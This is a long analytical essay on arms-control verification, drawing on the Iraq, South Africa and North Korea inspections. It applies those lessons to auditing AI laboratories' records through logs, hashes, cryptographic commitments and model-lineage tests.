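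The photographs don't settle the matter. UNSCOM's October 1995 report mentions shipping containers of equipment at the farm on 20 August, one day after the photograph in which UNSCOM saw none. Someone may have driven them back overnight, or they may have been under a roof. Either way, counting containers from the air was less reliable than the briefing suggested. Butler also told reporters that his team had cleared up a misunderstanding about the date of one photograph, according to the United Nations' *In progress at UNHQ* (1998). UNSCOM admitted that it could not be sure of its reconstruction.

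UNSCOM's reasoning was stronger when it asked what the boxes should have contained. Assembling a Scud requires integration drawings, which show how the parts fit together, and making nerve agent by the tonne requires a recipe. UNSCOM found neither. It also found nothing useful on how Iraq had turned biological agents into weapons, although Iraq had just admitted to doing so. The archives of the Defence Ministry and of the headquarters that ran the military factories were missing too, even though senior Iraqi officials had recently said that the ministry's records were intact and detailed.

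A paper that UNSCOM seized in March 1998 added to the suspicion. Iraq had said that a factory that made missile launchers gathered all its documents by September 1991 and handed them to Hussein Kamel's men for destruction by October. The paper recorded a February 1993 meeting at that factory, where staff promised to move documents to "alternative sites", destroy some others and keep the commercial ones.

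Amir Al-Saadi, an adviser to Saddam Hussein, gave Iraq's answer to the Council the day before Butler spoke. In his account, Hussein Kamel and a few others had kept the papers without the government's knowledge, and the government handed them over as soon as it found out. It then ordered its staff to cooperate, and UNSCOM responded in June 1996 by setting up a section to investigate concealment, which suspected that Iraq was hiding as many as 25 missiles. The section sent teams into ministries, Republican Guard bases, a church, a monastery and eventually the presidential palaces, and he said they found nothing.

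The claim that one man had hidden everything was weak. A document from the farm, dated April 1991, relayed orders from a "high-level Committee" about how to disguise a nuclear weapons plant. Iraq also refused to give UNSCOM its investigation of the farm affair. It said there had been no investigation, though it had earlier said that the military industry's security staff had carried one out. But Al-Saadi's remark about the searches was fair. There was good evidence that the boxes did not hold the whole archive, much weaker evidence that the missing papers still existed in 1998, and even weaker evidence that there were weapons to go with them.

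### Evidence from outside the archive

UNSCOM had made its best discoveries about biological weapons by asking foreign suppliers and their governments what Iraq had bought, without any Iraqi laboratory notebook. Iraq had imported far more growth media, the nutrients used to grow bacteria, than its hospitals and laboratories could have needed. On 1 July 1995, five weeks before the defection, UNSCOM's evidence about these imports forced Iraq to admit that it had produced biological agents.

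UNSCOM used a material balance, in which whatever came in must equal what the programme used, what Iraq destroyed and what is left over. In 1998 UNSCOM knew of yeast extract imports that Iraq had not reported, enough to grow three to four times as much anthrax as Iraq had declared. Iraq replied that UNSCOM had confused the order with one for a forensic laboratory. The imports limited how much anthrax Iraq could have made, but they did not show that anyone had used the extract.

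UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* describes how Iraq's statements about VX grew in the same way. In 1991 Iraq declared only laboratory research. By 1995 UNSCOM had evidence of much more, and in 1996 Iraq declared that it had made 3.9 tonnes of VX and 60 tonnes of the key chemicals for it, and had bought about 650 tonnes of other ingredients. No single source would have revealed this. Purchase records showed the ingredients, documents and defectors described the work, former suppliers confirmed the sales, and interviews with Iraqi scientists revealed gaps in the declarations. Laboratory analysis found traces of VX on production equipment only in 1997, when inspectors already knew which plant to test.

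In February 1998, international experts reviewed the VX file with Iraqi officials in Baghdad, using the farm documents, interviews, samples and information from governments (UNSCOM, 1998). They concluded that Iraq had possessed enough ingredients for 200 tonnes of VX, about fifty times what it admitted to making. Iraq answered that every batch had failed. It cited a report that the VX from 1988 had lost all its purity within a month, and noted that VX was not listed in the plant's inventory at the end of 1990 or in a list of munitions from January 1991. But UNSCOM had found traces of a chemical that stabilises VX, which was hard to reconcile with Iraq's claim that its VX was unstable.

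Both sides were now basing their arguments on gaps in the records. Iraq cited the absence of VX from two lists as proof that it had none. UNSCOM treated the lack of production records for 1990 as a reason to think Iraq might have had some. A missing entry in an inventory is good evidence if the inventory is complete, but nobody outside the Iraqi government could tell whether the VX records were complete.

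Inspectors tested individual documents in similar ways. Iraq produced a paper to support its claim that it had destroyed 15 special warheads at a site called Nibai on 9 July 1991. UNSCOM's aerial photographs from that day showed no warheads or destruction there. Iraq relied on one page of a diary for its account of which biological agent had gone into which warhead. Another page contradicted that account, and Iraq said it had recently destroyed the rest of the diary. Inspectors also opened a recovered bomb that should have held aflatoxin, a poison from mould, and it tested positive for botulinum toxin instead.

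### Why Al Hakam passed inspection

Al Hakam was Iraq's main purpose-built factory for biological agents. Iraq declared it in May 1991 as a plant for making vaccines or single-cell protein, a food made from microbes. UN inspectors visited that September and again in 1992, 1993 and 1994 without proving that it made biological agents.

The inspectors had noticed many odd things about the site. Anti-aircraft units surrounded it, the buildings resembled bunkers, and some equipment had come from other facilities. The builders had obviously been in a hurry, and the plant made little economic sense. But before any inspectors arrived, Iraq had cleaned the site, removed the records, altered the equipment and rehearsed a cover story. The first inspectors took several samples, and the single laboratory that tested them found no trace of biological weapons.

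The inspectors also relied too heavily on their own experience. Al Hakam had few of the sealed rooms and air filters that laboratories in rich countries use to contain dangerous germs, so the inspectors concluded that nobody could be growing such germs there. As leading specialists, they expected an ambitious programme that made viruses or dried bacteria. Iraq was instead making bacterial agents with a moderate risk of escape, and it accepted that risk.

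A second factory, at Al Dawrah, was even better disguised because a foreign company had built it as a real plant for making foot-and-mouth vaccine. Inspectors saw that it could produce biological agents, but they found no changes to its original design and judged it legitimate. They took no samples there before 1995, when Iraq admitted having used it for weapons.

UNMOVIC's practical lessons included arriving quickly, sampling widely, sending samples to more than one laboratory and keeping some for better tests later. Its most general advice was that inspectors should gather and verify facts on site, and that a separate evaluation should then weigh those facts against everything known about the wider programme. The first teams at these sites had collected and assessed facts at the same time.

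This might have made a difference at Al Hakam. An inspector in the plant had to decide whether its strange features outweighed the negative samples and poor containment. An analyst with reports from several sites could have compared them with the import figures for growth media, once those came in, and asked where Iraq was using it all. Dividing the work this way has a drawback, because a specialist on site can follow up a strange answer at once, while an analyst in New York may not think of the right question until the team has flown home. It also would not have corrected the mistaken belief about containment if the analysts had shared it.

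### The opposite mistake

After 1995, UNSCOM refused to accept that missing documents did not exist and insisted that Iraq was withholding them. It had good reason, since Iraq had repeatedly denied having papers that later turned up. Iraq complained that UNSCOM now presumed every record still existed and treated each failure to produce one as further concealment.

Iraq and UNSCOM disagreed about what Iraq had to do to complete the disarmament process. Iraq wanted a fixed list of questions. UNSCOM resisted because Iraq could then answer those questions and keep quiet about anything the inspectors had not thought to ask. That fear was reasonable, but without a fixed list, a government with nothing left to hide had no way to prove it. In June 1998 Butler did present a list of priority issues, and his experts told the Council that complete verification might not be possible in every case. Butler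 said that how much verification would be enough was a political question.

UNSCOM was careful to say in its January 1999 report that nobody could verify Iraq's claim to have no weapons left, not that Iraq had some. But it also warned that if Iraq could not resolve the priority issues, this would point to "more ominous explanations" for the other gaps in its account. Some gaps did look ominous. Iraq said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas around the end of the war and that their contents would have decayed long ago. When inspectors tested a dozen shells from an old store in 1998, the mustard was still at least 94 per cent pure.

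Inspectors withdrew from Iraq in 1998 and did not return until November 2002, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, this time under UNMOVIC and the IAEA. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*, Iraq delivered a 12,000-page declaration that December, most of it recycled, and both bodies called it incomplete. Their teams carried out 750 inspections at 550 sites before mid-March 2003. They found violations, notably the Al Samoud-2 missile, which outside experts judged could exceed the permitted range. In March UNMOVIC still listed VX among the main unresolved questions.

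The United States and Britain invaded on 19 March. By July, three months after the fall of Baghdad, they had found virtually no weapons of mass destruction, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). Iraq had said since 1992 that it had destroyed the weapons and had no proper record of doing so, and this now seemed the most likely reason for many of the gaps. Even under occupation nobody could complete the account, and, as in Germany in 1945, papers that had already been destroyed could not be recovered. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country under the occupation, also reported that Iraq had not adequately explained what became of its VX programme, as UNMOVIC notes.

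The failed searches before the war should have been treated as some evidence that Iraq did not have what inspectors were looking for. A fruitless visit could not clear a site, since Al Hakam had passed inspection. But missile launchers and working factories are harder to hide than paper, and the longer well-informed searches for them failed, the less likely it became that Iraq had them.

A simple calculation shows how little a missing record may prove. Suppose inspectors think it equally likely that a state has hidden its weapons and that it has destroyed them. If it hid them, there is a 95 per cent chance that it will fail to produce convincing destruction records. If it destroyed them secretly and in haste, there is a 90 per cent chance of the same failure. When the records do not appear, the probability that the state is hiding weapons rises from 50 per cent to

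0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51 per cent.

The inspectors have learned almost nothing. Now suppose the state had to keep records from the beginning, so that, if it had destroyed its weapons, it would have only a 10 per cent chance of lacking proof. The same missing records would then raise the probability that it still had weapons to about 90 per cent. Inspectors can therefore interpret a gap in the records only if they know how likely an honest state would be to have one.

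Iraq's experience is a strong argument for settling the rules on records before anyone destroys anything. If an AI agreement required a laboratory to delete a model and its staff did so without inspectors present, the laboratory would struggle to prove the deletion, as Iraq did in 1992 with the weapons it had destroyed, and it would have even less physical evidence. Inspectors could instead identify the files first, watch the deletion and keep a signed record of it. They would still have to check whether anyone had made another copy.

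## Checking a declaration against independent evidence

UNSCOM uncovered Iraq's biological weapons programme through the sales records of foreign suppliers, which Iraq had no way to alter. Nuclear inspectors routinely compare a state's own figures with evidence the state cannot easily change, such as the weight of a drum of uranium, the dust on a laboratory wall or another country's export papers.

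*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) sorts the IAEA's evidence into three streams: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including news reports, scientific papers and tips from other governments. Analysts compare the three and reach a conclusion about each country roughly once a year. To get away with a false declaration, a state therefore has to keep the other two streams consistent with it.

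### Counting uranium

The IAEA concentrates on uranium and plutonium because getting enough of them in the right form is the hardest step in making a bomb, as Baker explained in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Both are also fairly rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track.

Each plant submits an itemised list of its nuclear material, giving the type, quantity, form and location of every item. Inspectors weigh and sample the items, then calculate a material balance, as UNSCOM did for Iraq's growth media:

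material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Even without theft, the amount of uranium inspectors measure almost never matches the declared amount exactly, because scales and laboratory tests have errors and some uranium sticks to the inside of the pipes. Inspectors have to decide how big a gap must be before they treat it as a possible sign of theft.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state declares that an enrichment plant, now closed, made 500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 per cent uranium-235). Inspectors weigh the stock and find 500 kilograms, but the state might have hidden more. So they use the plant's operating logs to calculate how much it should have made. It ran for 3,000 days at an average of 0.18 kilograms a day, or 540 kilograms in total. If a bomb needs 25 kilograms, the 40-kilogram gap is enough for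 one.

Whether 40 kilograms is alarming depends on the errors. Say the weighing has a standard error of 5 kilograms and the estimate from the logs has one of 32 kilograms, because the logs are rough. If the two errors are independent, they combine to

√(5² + 32²) ≈ 32 kilograms.

An honest state would show a gap of 40 kilograms or more about one time in nine, so such a gap gives inspectors little reason to accuse anyone. If the logs were detailed enough to cut the error in the estimate to 11 kilograms, the combined error would fall to 12 kilograms, and an honest state would show a gap that large only about once in 2,000 times.

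The table assumes that the inspectors raise the alarm at a gap that an honest state would exceed one time in twenty.

| | Rough logs | Detailed logs |
|---|---|---|
| Combined error | 32 kg | 12 kg |
| Gap that raises the alarm | 53 kg | 20 kg |
| Chance of an alarm if 25 kg is missing | 19% | 66% |

With rough logs, the state could probably keep enough material for a bomb without anyone noticing. Rough logs would also leave an honest state unable to prove that it kept nothing. If the plant had made ten times as much and the percentage errors stayed the same, even with the detailed logs inspectors would detect missing material only at about 200 kilograms, enough for eight bombs.

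The balance also covers only declared plants. Uranium that goes from a secret mine to a secret plant never enters the accounts, so they can still balance perfectly.

### A duty to declare research

Before the Gulf War, the IAEA mostly checked what states had declared. Rich Hooper, a former inspector, describes the result in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations recorded for PNNL, an American government laboratory. At Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, inspectors could visit only four specific locations among hundreds of buildings. Every part of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had begun at that site.

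The IAEA responded with the *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), usually known as the Additional Protocol, which is the standard text for an agreement that states can add to their existing ones. It requires a state to declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle even if the work involves no nuclear material. For example, a state would have to declare a team that designs a new centrifuge and only ever spins it empty. This requirement is the closest precedent for making a state declare its AI research.

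The state must give a general description of the research that its government funds, authorises or controls anywhere in the world, and say where it takes place. It must also submit its approved plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years, including planned research. The first declaration is due within 180 days, with an update by 15 May each year. If nothing has changed, the state must confirm that. It therefore can't excuse a later omission by claiming it wasn't asked.

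The duty to report private research is much weaker. The state need only make "every reasonable effort" to do so, and only if the work relates to enrichment, reprocessing (separating plutonium from used fuel) or the treatment of certain wastes. The definition of research also leaves out "theoretical or basic scientific research".

Inspectors have limited means of checking any of this. The protocol bars them from verifying the declarations "mechanistically or systematically". They may visit a declared research site away from the main nuclear sites only to settle a question or an inconsistency, normally with at least 24 hours' notice, and they usually have to let the state explain first. There, they can look around, take samples, measure radiation and examine relevant production and shipping records, but laboratory notebooks are not among the records listed. The state can ask for managed access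 to protect commercial secrets, and if it can't let the inspectors in, it must try to satisfy them by other means.

The exemption for theory makes sense for nuclear research because a better way to enrich uranium still requires a plant, which inspectors have some chance of finding. In AI, the same exemption could remove much of the research on algorithms from the declaration, and a large training run that uses a new method may look like any other. Negotiators would have to decide where theory stops, and laboratories would have a reason to classify as much of their work as possible as theoretical.

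Even a vague declaration is useful because other evidence can contradict it. Suppose a state declares no research on laser enrichment, and inspectors then find that one of its institutes has bought the specialised lasers used for it. This inconsistency gives them grounds to ask questions and perhaps to visit.

The protocol makes some of these contradictions easier to find by requiring states to report exports of listed nuclear equipment every quarter. The IAEA can then ask the importing state to confirm what it received, so a government that wants to conceal a purchase needs the seller's government to conceal it too.

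Inspectors in Iraq had done something similar item by item. They recorded the model and serial number of nearly every relevant machine they found, then wrote to the manufacturer, through its government, to ask what else it had sold to Iraq. If the company had sold five machines and they had found only one, they went back and asked where the other four were. They could sometimes check the answers against physical evidence. Hooper recalls that a winding machine for making centrifuge rotors, stopped by sanctions on its way to Iraq, ended up in an Austrian warehouse. Resin from it exactly matched resin on rotors inspectors had taken from Iraq.

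Baker found no known major failures in the IAEA's system where the Additional Protocol was in force, while the older system, which focused on declared sites, had repeatedly missed secret ones. This is encouraging, but there had been few known attempts to cheat, and an undiscovered violation would not be counted as a failure.

### South Africa's production records

When South Africa signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA on 16 September 1991, it had been making enriched uranium for well over a decade, and its declared stock included hundreds of kilograms. Inspectors could weigh every declared ingot, but this would not show whether there had once been more.

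The IAEA's member states asked for a check that South Africa's inventory was complete. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), South Africa first offered the operating records of its Pilot Enrichment Plant, which had produced highly enriched uranium between 1978 and 1989. When the inspectors said this wasn't enough, South Africa added the plant's accounts, its electricity consumption since 1980, the records of a second plant that made low-enriched uranium, and figures for imports. The rules required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but the inspectors could use many that went back to the mid-1970s because it had kept them.

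The team first tried to account for all the uranium-235, and the totals did not match. An enrichment plant divides uranium into a small amount of valuable product and a much larger amount of depleted uranium, which still contains a little uranium-235. The South Africans had measured the product carefully but had no formal programme for controlling the measurements of the depleted uranium, because it was worth so little.

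Small errors in measuring the depleted uranium can be large compared with the figures for the enriched product. Suppose a laboratory measures the uranium-235 content of 100 tonnes of depleted uranium as 0.4 per cent. If the true content is 0.42 per cent, the accounts are wrong by 20 kilograms of uranium-235.

Hooper tried to work out how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made. He and his colleagues went through 15 years of operations with hand calculators, using the logs to establish which parts of the plant had been running and how much uranium they had lost. He did not learn the declared figure until he had given his own estimate. This was a sensible precaution, because an analyst who knows the expected answer may stop looking for mistakes when he reaches it.

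The plant used an unusual process with chemical losses that outsiders did not understand. South African scientists and operators explained them, and Hooper says that the team would have had no chance without this help. Relying on it was also a possible weakness, because if the scientists had exaggerated the losses, the inspectors would have underestimated production, and the missing uranium could have been in a bunker. Technical reports gave the inspectors some protection against this, because they were written during the plant's lifetime, when nobody knew that the IAEA would read them.

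By September 1993, after four more visits, the discrepancy for the pilot plant was much smaller. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was consistent with the declaration. That finding still allows for a gap smaller than the margin of error. Work on the second plant took longer. Heinonen (2014) notes in *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* that the IAEA was still checking whether the account of low-enriched uranium production was complete after the 1993 report.

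South Africa's own records can be treated as independent evidence because a forger would have had to invent 15 years of logs that agreed with the electricity figures, the registers of uranium going in and out, and the analyses of the remaining material. The inspectors also took samples of the records, and laboratories in several countries, including the FBI's, dated the ink and paper and all got the same result. Hooper was already convinced the records were genuine, because he had come to recognise the habits of individual clerks and did not believe that anyone could fake them. The laboratory tests are better evidence, since a good forger might have fooled Hooper.

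South Africa would not name the foreign suppliers of some of its uranium and withheld the shipping papers, so inspectors could not compare its import figures with the sellers' records. They used samples as a partial check instead, and found no sign that imported low-enriched uranium had gone into the enrichment plants.

#### A correct inventory and a hidden weapons programme

During the same investigation, the inspectors missed something much bigger than a few kilograms of uranium. In 1992 they followed a tip to Vastrap, a military range in the Kalahari Desert, and found a metal building that the South Africans said the air force used for storage and as a workshop. They took samples and reported no evidence that anyone had tested nuclear explosives there. South Africa had also told them about an abandoned plan for a research reactor near Mosselbay on the coast. They didn't visit that site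 because nobody had built anything there.

On 24 March 1993, South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. According to the IAEA's 1993 report, South Africa had dug two shafts for nuclear tests at Vastrap in 1976 and 1977, and had planned a reactor near Mosselbay partly to produce plutonium and tritium for the weapons programme.

Strictly speaking, the 1992 finding about Vastrap was correct, since South Africa never carried out a test there. The announcement also did not reveal any missing uranium, because South Africa had melted down the material from its bombs and returned it to the civilian stock before the safeguards agreement came into force. The inspectors had already counted that material and had a good inventory of the uranium, but they did not know what most of it had been for.

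Demetrius Perricos, who led the team, later said that the IAEA would have had to raise the question itself, because South Africa had far too much highly enriched uranium for its one research reactor. He may be right, but the 1992 report contains no such suspicion. An AI laboratory could similarly declare every model it had trained without admitting that one was for a banned purpose.

The inspectors then had to check that South Africa had ended the weapons programme, but by 23 March, the day before the announcement, officials had destroyed most of the classified documents. Enough records remained to answer the most important question. The weapons maker's dismantling records matched the atomic energy corporation's accounts for highly enriched uranium, and the numbers on surviving components matched the log books for the weapons. The staff had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium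 in the experimental devices, because they regarded it as ordinary metal.

Perricos and a colleague who could follow Afrikaans spent about four days in a vault comparing the remaining papers. Afterwards, inspectors followed trucks full of records into the desert, where the records were burned. The papers proved that South Africa had dismantled its bombs, but they could also have helped someone build new ones. Perricos admitted that he couldn't guarantee there were no copies.

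### North Korea's mismatched samples

North Korea said in its first declaration to the IAEA, in 1992, that it had separated only a small quantity of plutonium, which Perricos remembers as a few grams. Inspectors visited what the North Koreans called a chemical laboratory and found a building larger than a standard reprocessing plant. They wiped surfaces there and took samples of the plutonium and the waste.

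Reprocessing always leaves a little plutonium in the waste. If the separated plutonium and the waste come from the same fuel, the plutonium in both should contain the same proportions of isotopes, the heavier and lighter forms of the element. The proportions in the North Korean samples did not match, as Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, noted.

The obvious explanation was that North Korea had reprocessed more fuel than it had declared. But inspectors could not determine from the mismatched samples whether it had separated a few extra grams of plutonium, which would be an embarrassing error, or several kilograms, which would be enough for a bomb. To narrow the estimate, they needed to examine more waste.

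Satellite photographs had shown the inspectors where some of the nuclear waste might be. They recognised the layout of a waste site because Iraq had one like it, and Russia had supplied both. Later pictures showed that the North Koreans had covered the site with earth and planted trees on it. In early 1993, the IAEA showed the photographs to its governing board and asked it to support a special inspection, which the agency already had the right to carry out but had been reluctant to use. The board agreed, but North Korea refused the inspection and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

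Hooper thinks the photographs set a more important precedent than the board's support. Until then, the board had held that the IAEA should not use information that only some states could provide. That rule treated members equally, but because few of them had spy satellites, it also deprived inspectors of some of the best evidence about undeclared sites. Accepting such evidence created a different problem, since the governments that supplied it could choose what to show.

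The Americans negotiated a freeze of North Korea's facilities in 1994, and the IAEA monitored it, but the freeze did not settle what North Korea had produced earlier. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) said North Korea was hiding information about the extent of that production. According to the Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program*, North Korea announced in December 2002 that it would expel the last two inspectors, and then did so. The institute's *Getting Back to Go* noted that the questions about North Korea's past plutonium work were still open after the inspectors left.

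The samples discredited the declaration, but nobody could correct it without North Korea's help. In South Africa, the first calculations also showed a discrepancy, but it shrank because the government provided more records and access to the people who understood them.

North Korea also made the mistake of letting inspectors take wipe samples before they had a formal right to them, because its officials did not know how much a laboratory could learn from dust. Another state might not repeat this mistake, since any government that has read about the case knows to clean more thoroughly or to refuse.

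### Forged and stolen documents

Inspectors also receive papers from foreign governments and defectors. Some are genuine and useful, but others are years out of date or forged. In the early 1990s, tips from intelligence agencies sent IAEA teams to many places in Iraq that had nothing to do with nuclear work.

The inspectors gradually built what they called a "coherent picture" of Iraq's programme from Iraq's declarations, their own visits and information from outsiders. By 2002 they had a database that let them compare a new claim with years of earlier findings. They could often tell that a defector was repeating something that had been true fifteen years before. If a claim was new and contradicted the picture, they looked for other evidence before acting on it.

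Checking every new report against existing beliefs is a sensible way to deal with unreliable tips, but it depends on those beliefs being right. The biological inspectors at Al Hakam had coherent beliefs that turned out to be wrong. An organisation that uses this method needs someone whose job is to doubt its beliefs.

In March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that letters that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger were not authentic. His staff had compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government. A forger can invent a sale fairly easily, but he also has to know how a particular office writes its letters and who was entitled to sign them. The comparison discredited the letters, but it could not prove that Iraq had never looked for uranium.

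The archive that Israel took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018 was a harder case. It was a large collection of files about past nuclear weapons work, and Iran dismissed it as a fabrication. Israel had good reasons to publicise the most damaging papers, and outsiders could not be sure what it had left out. But inspectors can test some claims in such an archive. If a document describes work with uranium at a particular place, they can take samples there. The IAEA later found uranium particles at some sites that Iran had not declared, which made Iran's blanket denial harder to believe but did not authenticate every document in the archive.

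### Why the method does not carry over to information

Inspectors can test nuclear documents in this way because uranium and plutonium are conserved. If someone removes a kilogram from a plant, the plant is a kilogram short and the material is somewhere else. Radioactive decay and reactors change the amounts, but in ways that physicists can calculate. Handling the material also leaves traces, and even a scrubbed laboratory may contain enough dust for a mass spectrometer to detect.

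Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counts the files on the laboratory's computers will find nothing missing, and the copy need not leave any physical trace. Digital records are also harder to date, because whoever controls the computer can usually change their timestamps. Replacing the ink in South Africa's 15 years of log books would have been harder.

Some of the South African method would still work. AI laboratories keep many overlapping logs, and someone who falsified one would have to alter the others to match. But a single administrator with access to all the logs could do that. The method therefore depends on different people controlling the logs, or on inspectors having copies from before the laboratory had a reason to change them.

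Research uses chips and electricity, which are physical. Krawec therefore considers a list of the hardware in a data centre the nearest AI equivalent to a nuclear inventory. She rates even this as hard to achieve at present because no international body has the power to demand it. Baker is more optimistic about verifying AI agreements, but his argument covers training on thousands of specialised chips and depends on governments first developing secure ways to inspect them. An account of how a laboratory had used its chips might reveal a large undeclared computation, but it would not show what the researchers had learned from it.

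## Making an inventory of an AI laboratory's research

The inspectors in South Africa could weigh ingots as well as read log books. At an AI laboratory, inspectors could count the computers by hand, but nearly everything else on the inventory would be a file. No inspectors have yet made such an inventory for a foreign government. Any who did would have to rely on ordinary record-keeping and on methods that researchers have mostly tried on small models.

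### What there is to list

Engineers keep code in a version-control system, a program that stores every change with its author, its date and usually a short explanation. This record shows an inspector which methods the laboratory uses, when someone added each one and who worked on it. With Git, the most common of these systems, an engineer who downloads a project normally gets its full history, which may fit on a laptop even for a large project. Code is therefore very easy to smuggle out and fairly hard to destroy completely. Falsifying the history is easier than destroying it, because Git takes the date of a change from the engineer's own computer and an administrator can rewrite the history on the main server. However, the copies on other people's laptops would then no longer match the rewritten history.

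A job scheduler is a program that assigns chips to users. Its log records who started each job, when it ran and on how many chips. The training code writes experiment logs as it runs, which record the settings and how well the model was doing at each stage. Together, these two kinds of log are the nearest equivalent to the operating logs of the South African plant. Both are usually stored on central servers. They are small enough to keep for years at almost no cost, but an administrator can delete years of them in a minute.

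An inspector can run checkpoints to see what the training produced. But a laboratory that saved 800 gigabytes of weights 1,000 times during a run would need 800 terabytes of storage, and several times that to be able to resume training from any checkpoint. The laboratory therefore has an innocent reason to delete most checkpoints, so the agreement would have to specify in advance which ones it must keep.

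Datasets show what a model could have learned. Fifteen trillion tokens of text take up very roughly 60 terabytes. In the same bulk storage, laboratories keep training environments, which are practice tasks with automatic marking, such as a broken program and a set of tests that the repaired version must pass. The environments are often much smaller than the text and easier to copy, and they may reveal more about the laboratory's aims, since somebody chose each task for the model to get good at. If the laboratory bought some of its data, inspectors could compare the suppliers' invoices with the laboratory's list, as UNSCOM did with growth media.

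Internal messages and documents help inspectors interpret the other records. A log may show that a job stopped after two days, while inspectors may learn from a message that the method worked so well that the team moved it to a larger group of chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that researchers often leave a paper trail because they benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments. He suggests that software could screen these records for banned work. Some records may be on other companies' servers, and a company can set its messages to delete automatically after a few weeks. Researchers who expect inspectors to read their messages can also talk in person instead.

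A laboratory cannot delete every copy of a paper it has published. Papers have dates that outsiders can confirm, and they list people, methods and sometimes the number of chips. Because the laboratory chose what to publish, its papers are a poor guide to everything it knows, but inspectors can use them to work out what other records should exist. If a paper reports twelve training runs, the laboratory should have logs for all twelve, or a good explanation for any that are missing.

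### Freezing and hashing the files

The inspectors would first need a fixed set of records to list. A laboratory can't stop work for months, so it would make a read-only copy of its storage at an agreed moment and list later work separately. It would also have to switch off automatic deletion.

Inspectors could then use hashes to recognise each file later without taking a copy home. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 method always gives 64 characters, whether the file is a one-line note or 800 gigabytes of weights. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

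Hashing a laboratory's files takes time but little skill. At one gigabyte a second, an 800-gigabyte file takes about 13 minutes. Ten petabytes would take one machine 116 days, or a hundred machines a little over a day.

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, but not that its contents are true or that the laboratory wrote it on the date it bears. If staff forge a log on Monday and inspectors hash it on Tuesday, the hash can only reveal changes made after that. Hashes recorded years before the inspection are much better evidence, because a forger would have had to guess that long ago what inspectors would want to know.

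For records that keep growing, the laboratory could keep a signed ledger. Each new entry contains the hash of the one before it, and the laboratory signs each entry with a secret key so that it can't later disown the entry. If someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 501. The laboratory could hide the change by recalculating and re-signing every later entry, so the ledger offers little protection if nobody else has a copy. Inspectors can detect a change to any earlier entry without holding a full copy, as long as the laboratory sends them the latest hash each day.

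### Committing to a list before revealing it

A laboratory would be reluctant to hand over a complete list of its projects on the first day of an agreement that might soon collapse. Governments are similarly reluctant to list their military sites, because an adversary could use the list to choose targets. Philippe, Glaser and Felten proposed a way around this problem in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), using North Korea as their example. The state would commit to a complete declaration at the start but reveal its contents only in stages, as talks and inspections progressed.

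A laboratory can use hashes to commit to an inventory without revealing its contents. Suppose it has 1,000 projects. It writes an entry for each project and adds a long random number to each entry, so that nobody can discover the contents by hashing likely guesses. It hashes every entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash is left. The inspectors receive that final hash on the first day.

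When the inspectors later ask about project 412, the laboratory gives them the project's entry, the random number and the ten other hashes they need to recalculate the final hash. If the result matches, that entry was on the list from the start. The inspectors learn nothing about the contents of the other 999 entries.

The laboratory could still leave a project off the list, but it would have to decide which one before knowing where the inspectors would look. If the inspectors later found a model without an entry, the laboratory could not add one. Iraq tended to admit what UNSCOM could already prove, and an escrow would make that approach much riskier.

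The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a similar system for AI called ZkAudit. A developer commits cryptographically to its training data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors ask their questions afterwards.

### Duplicates and family trees

Identical files have identical hashes, so a computer can group exact duplicates without anyone opening them. The inspectors should still record where every copy is, because a second copy of the weights in an unexpected building may be the most interesting entry in the inventory. Near-duplicates are harder to find. If an engineer stores each weight in one byte instead of two, the model may behave almost exactly as before, but its hash will be different.

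The next step is to trace the lineage of every model and link each model to the jobs that trained it. Inspectors would look for models without a parent and jobs without a result. For example, a job might have run on 2,000 chips for 12 days, using 576,000 chip-hours, and left no checkpoint. It may have failed, but if so, someone at the laboratory should remember it because of its size.

A laboratory might also lie about a model's parent, perhaps because the parent was prohibited. Inspectors can test this if they have both models' weights. Developers set a new model's weights to random numbers before training, and traces of those numbers remain afterward. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used these traces to work out whether two models had separate starting points.

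A model contains thousands of internal units in an arbitrary order. The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models are unrelated, the matches come out in random order. If one comes from the other, unit 1 tends to match unit 1, unit 2 tends to match unit 2, and so on, which would almost never happen by chance. Zhu and colleagues compared 21 public models of the same design and correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs, even when one model had been trained on another 750 billion tokens.

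A developer who expects this test can defeat it by shuffling the units, which doesn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues made a version that realigns the units first. This version doesn't give an exact probability that a match is due to chance, but it distinguished related models from unrelated ones, even when their designs differed. They used it to identify which layers of an 8-billion-weight model from Meta were used in a 3-billion-weight one.

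These tests do not cover distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an old one's answers. Zhu and colleagues count the new model as independent because it has its own random starting point. This is a serious gap for inspectors, because a laboratory could pass on much of a banned model's ability to a new model that the tests would not link to it. Inspectors would have a better chance of noticing distillation in the logs, since the old model has to run for a long time to produce enough answers.

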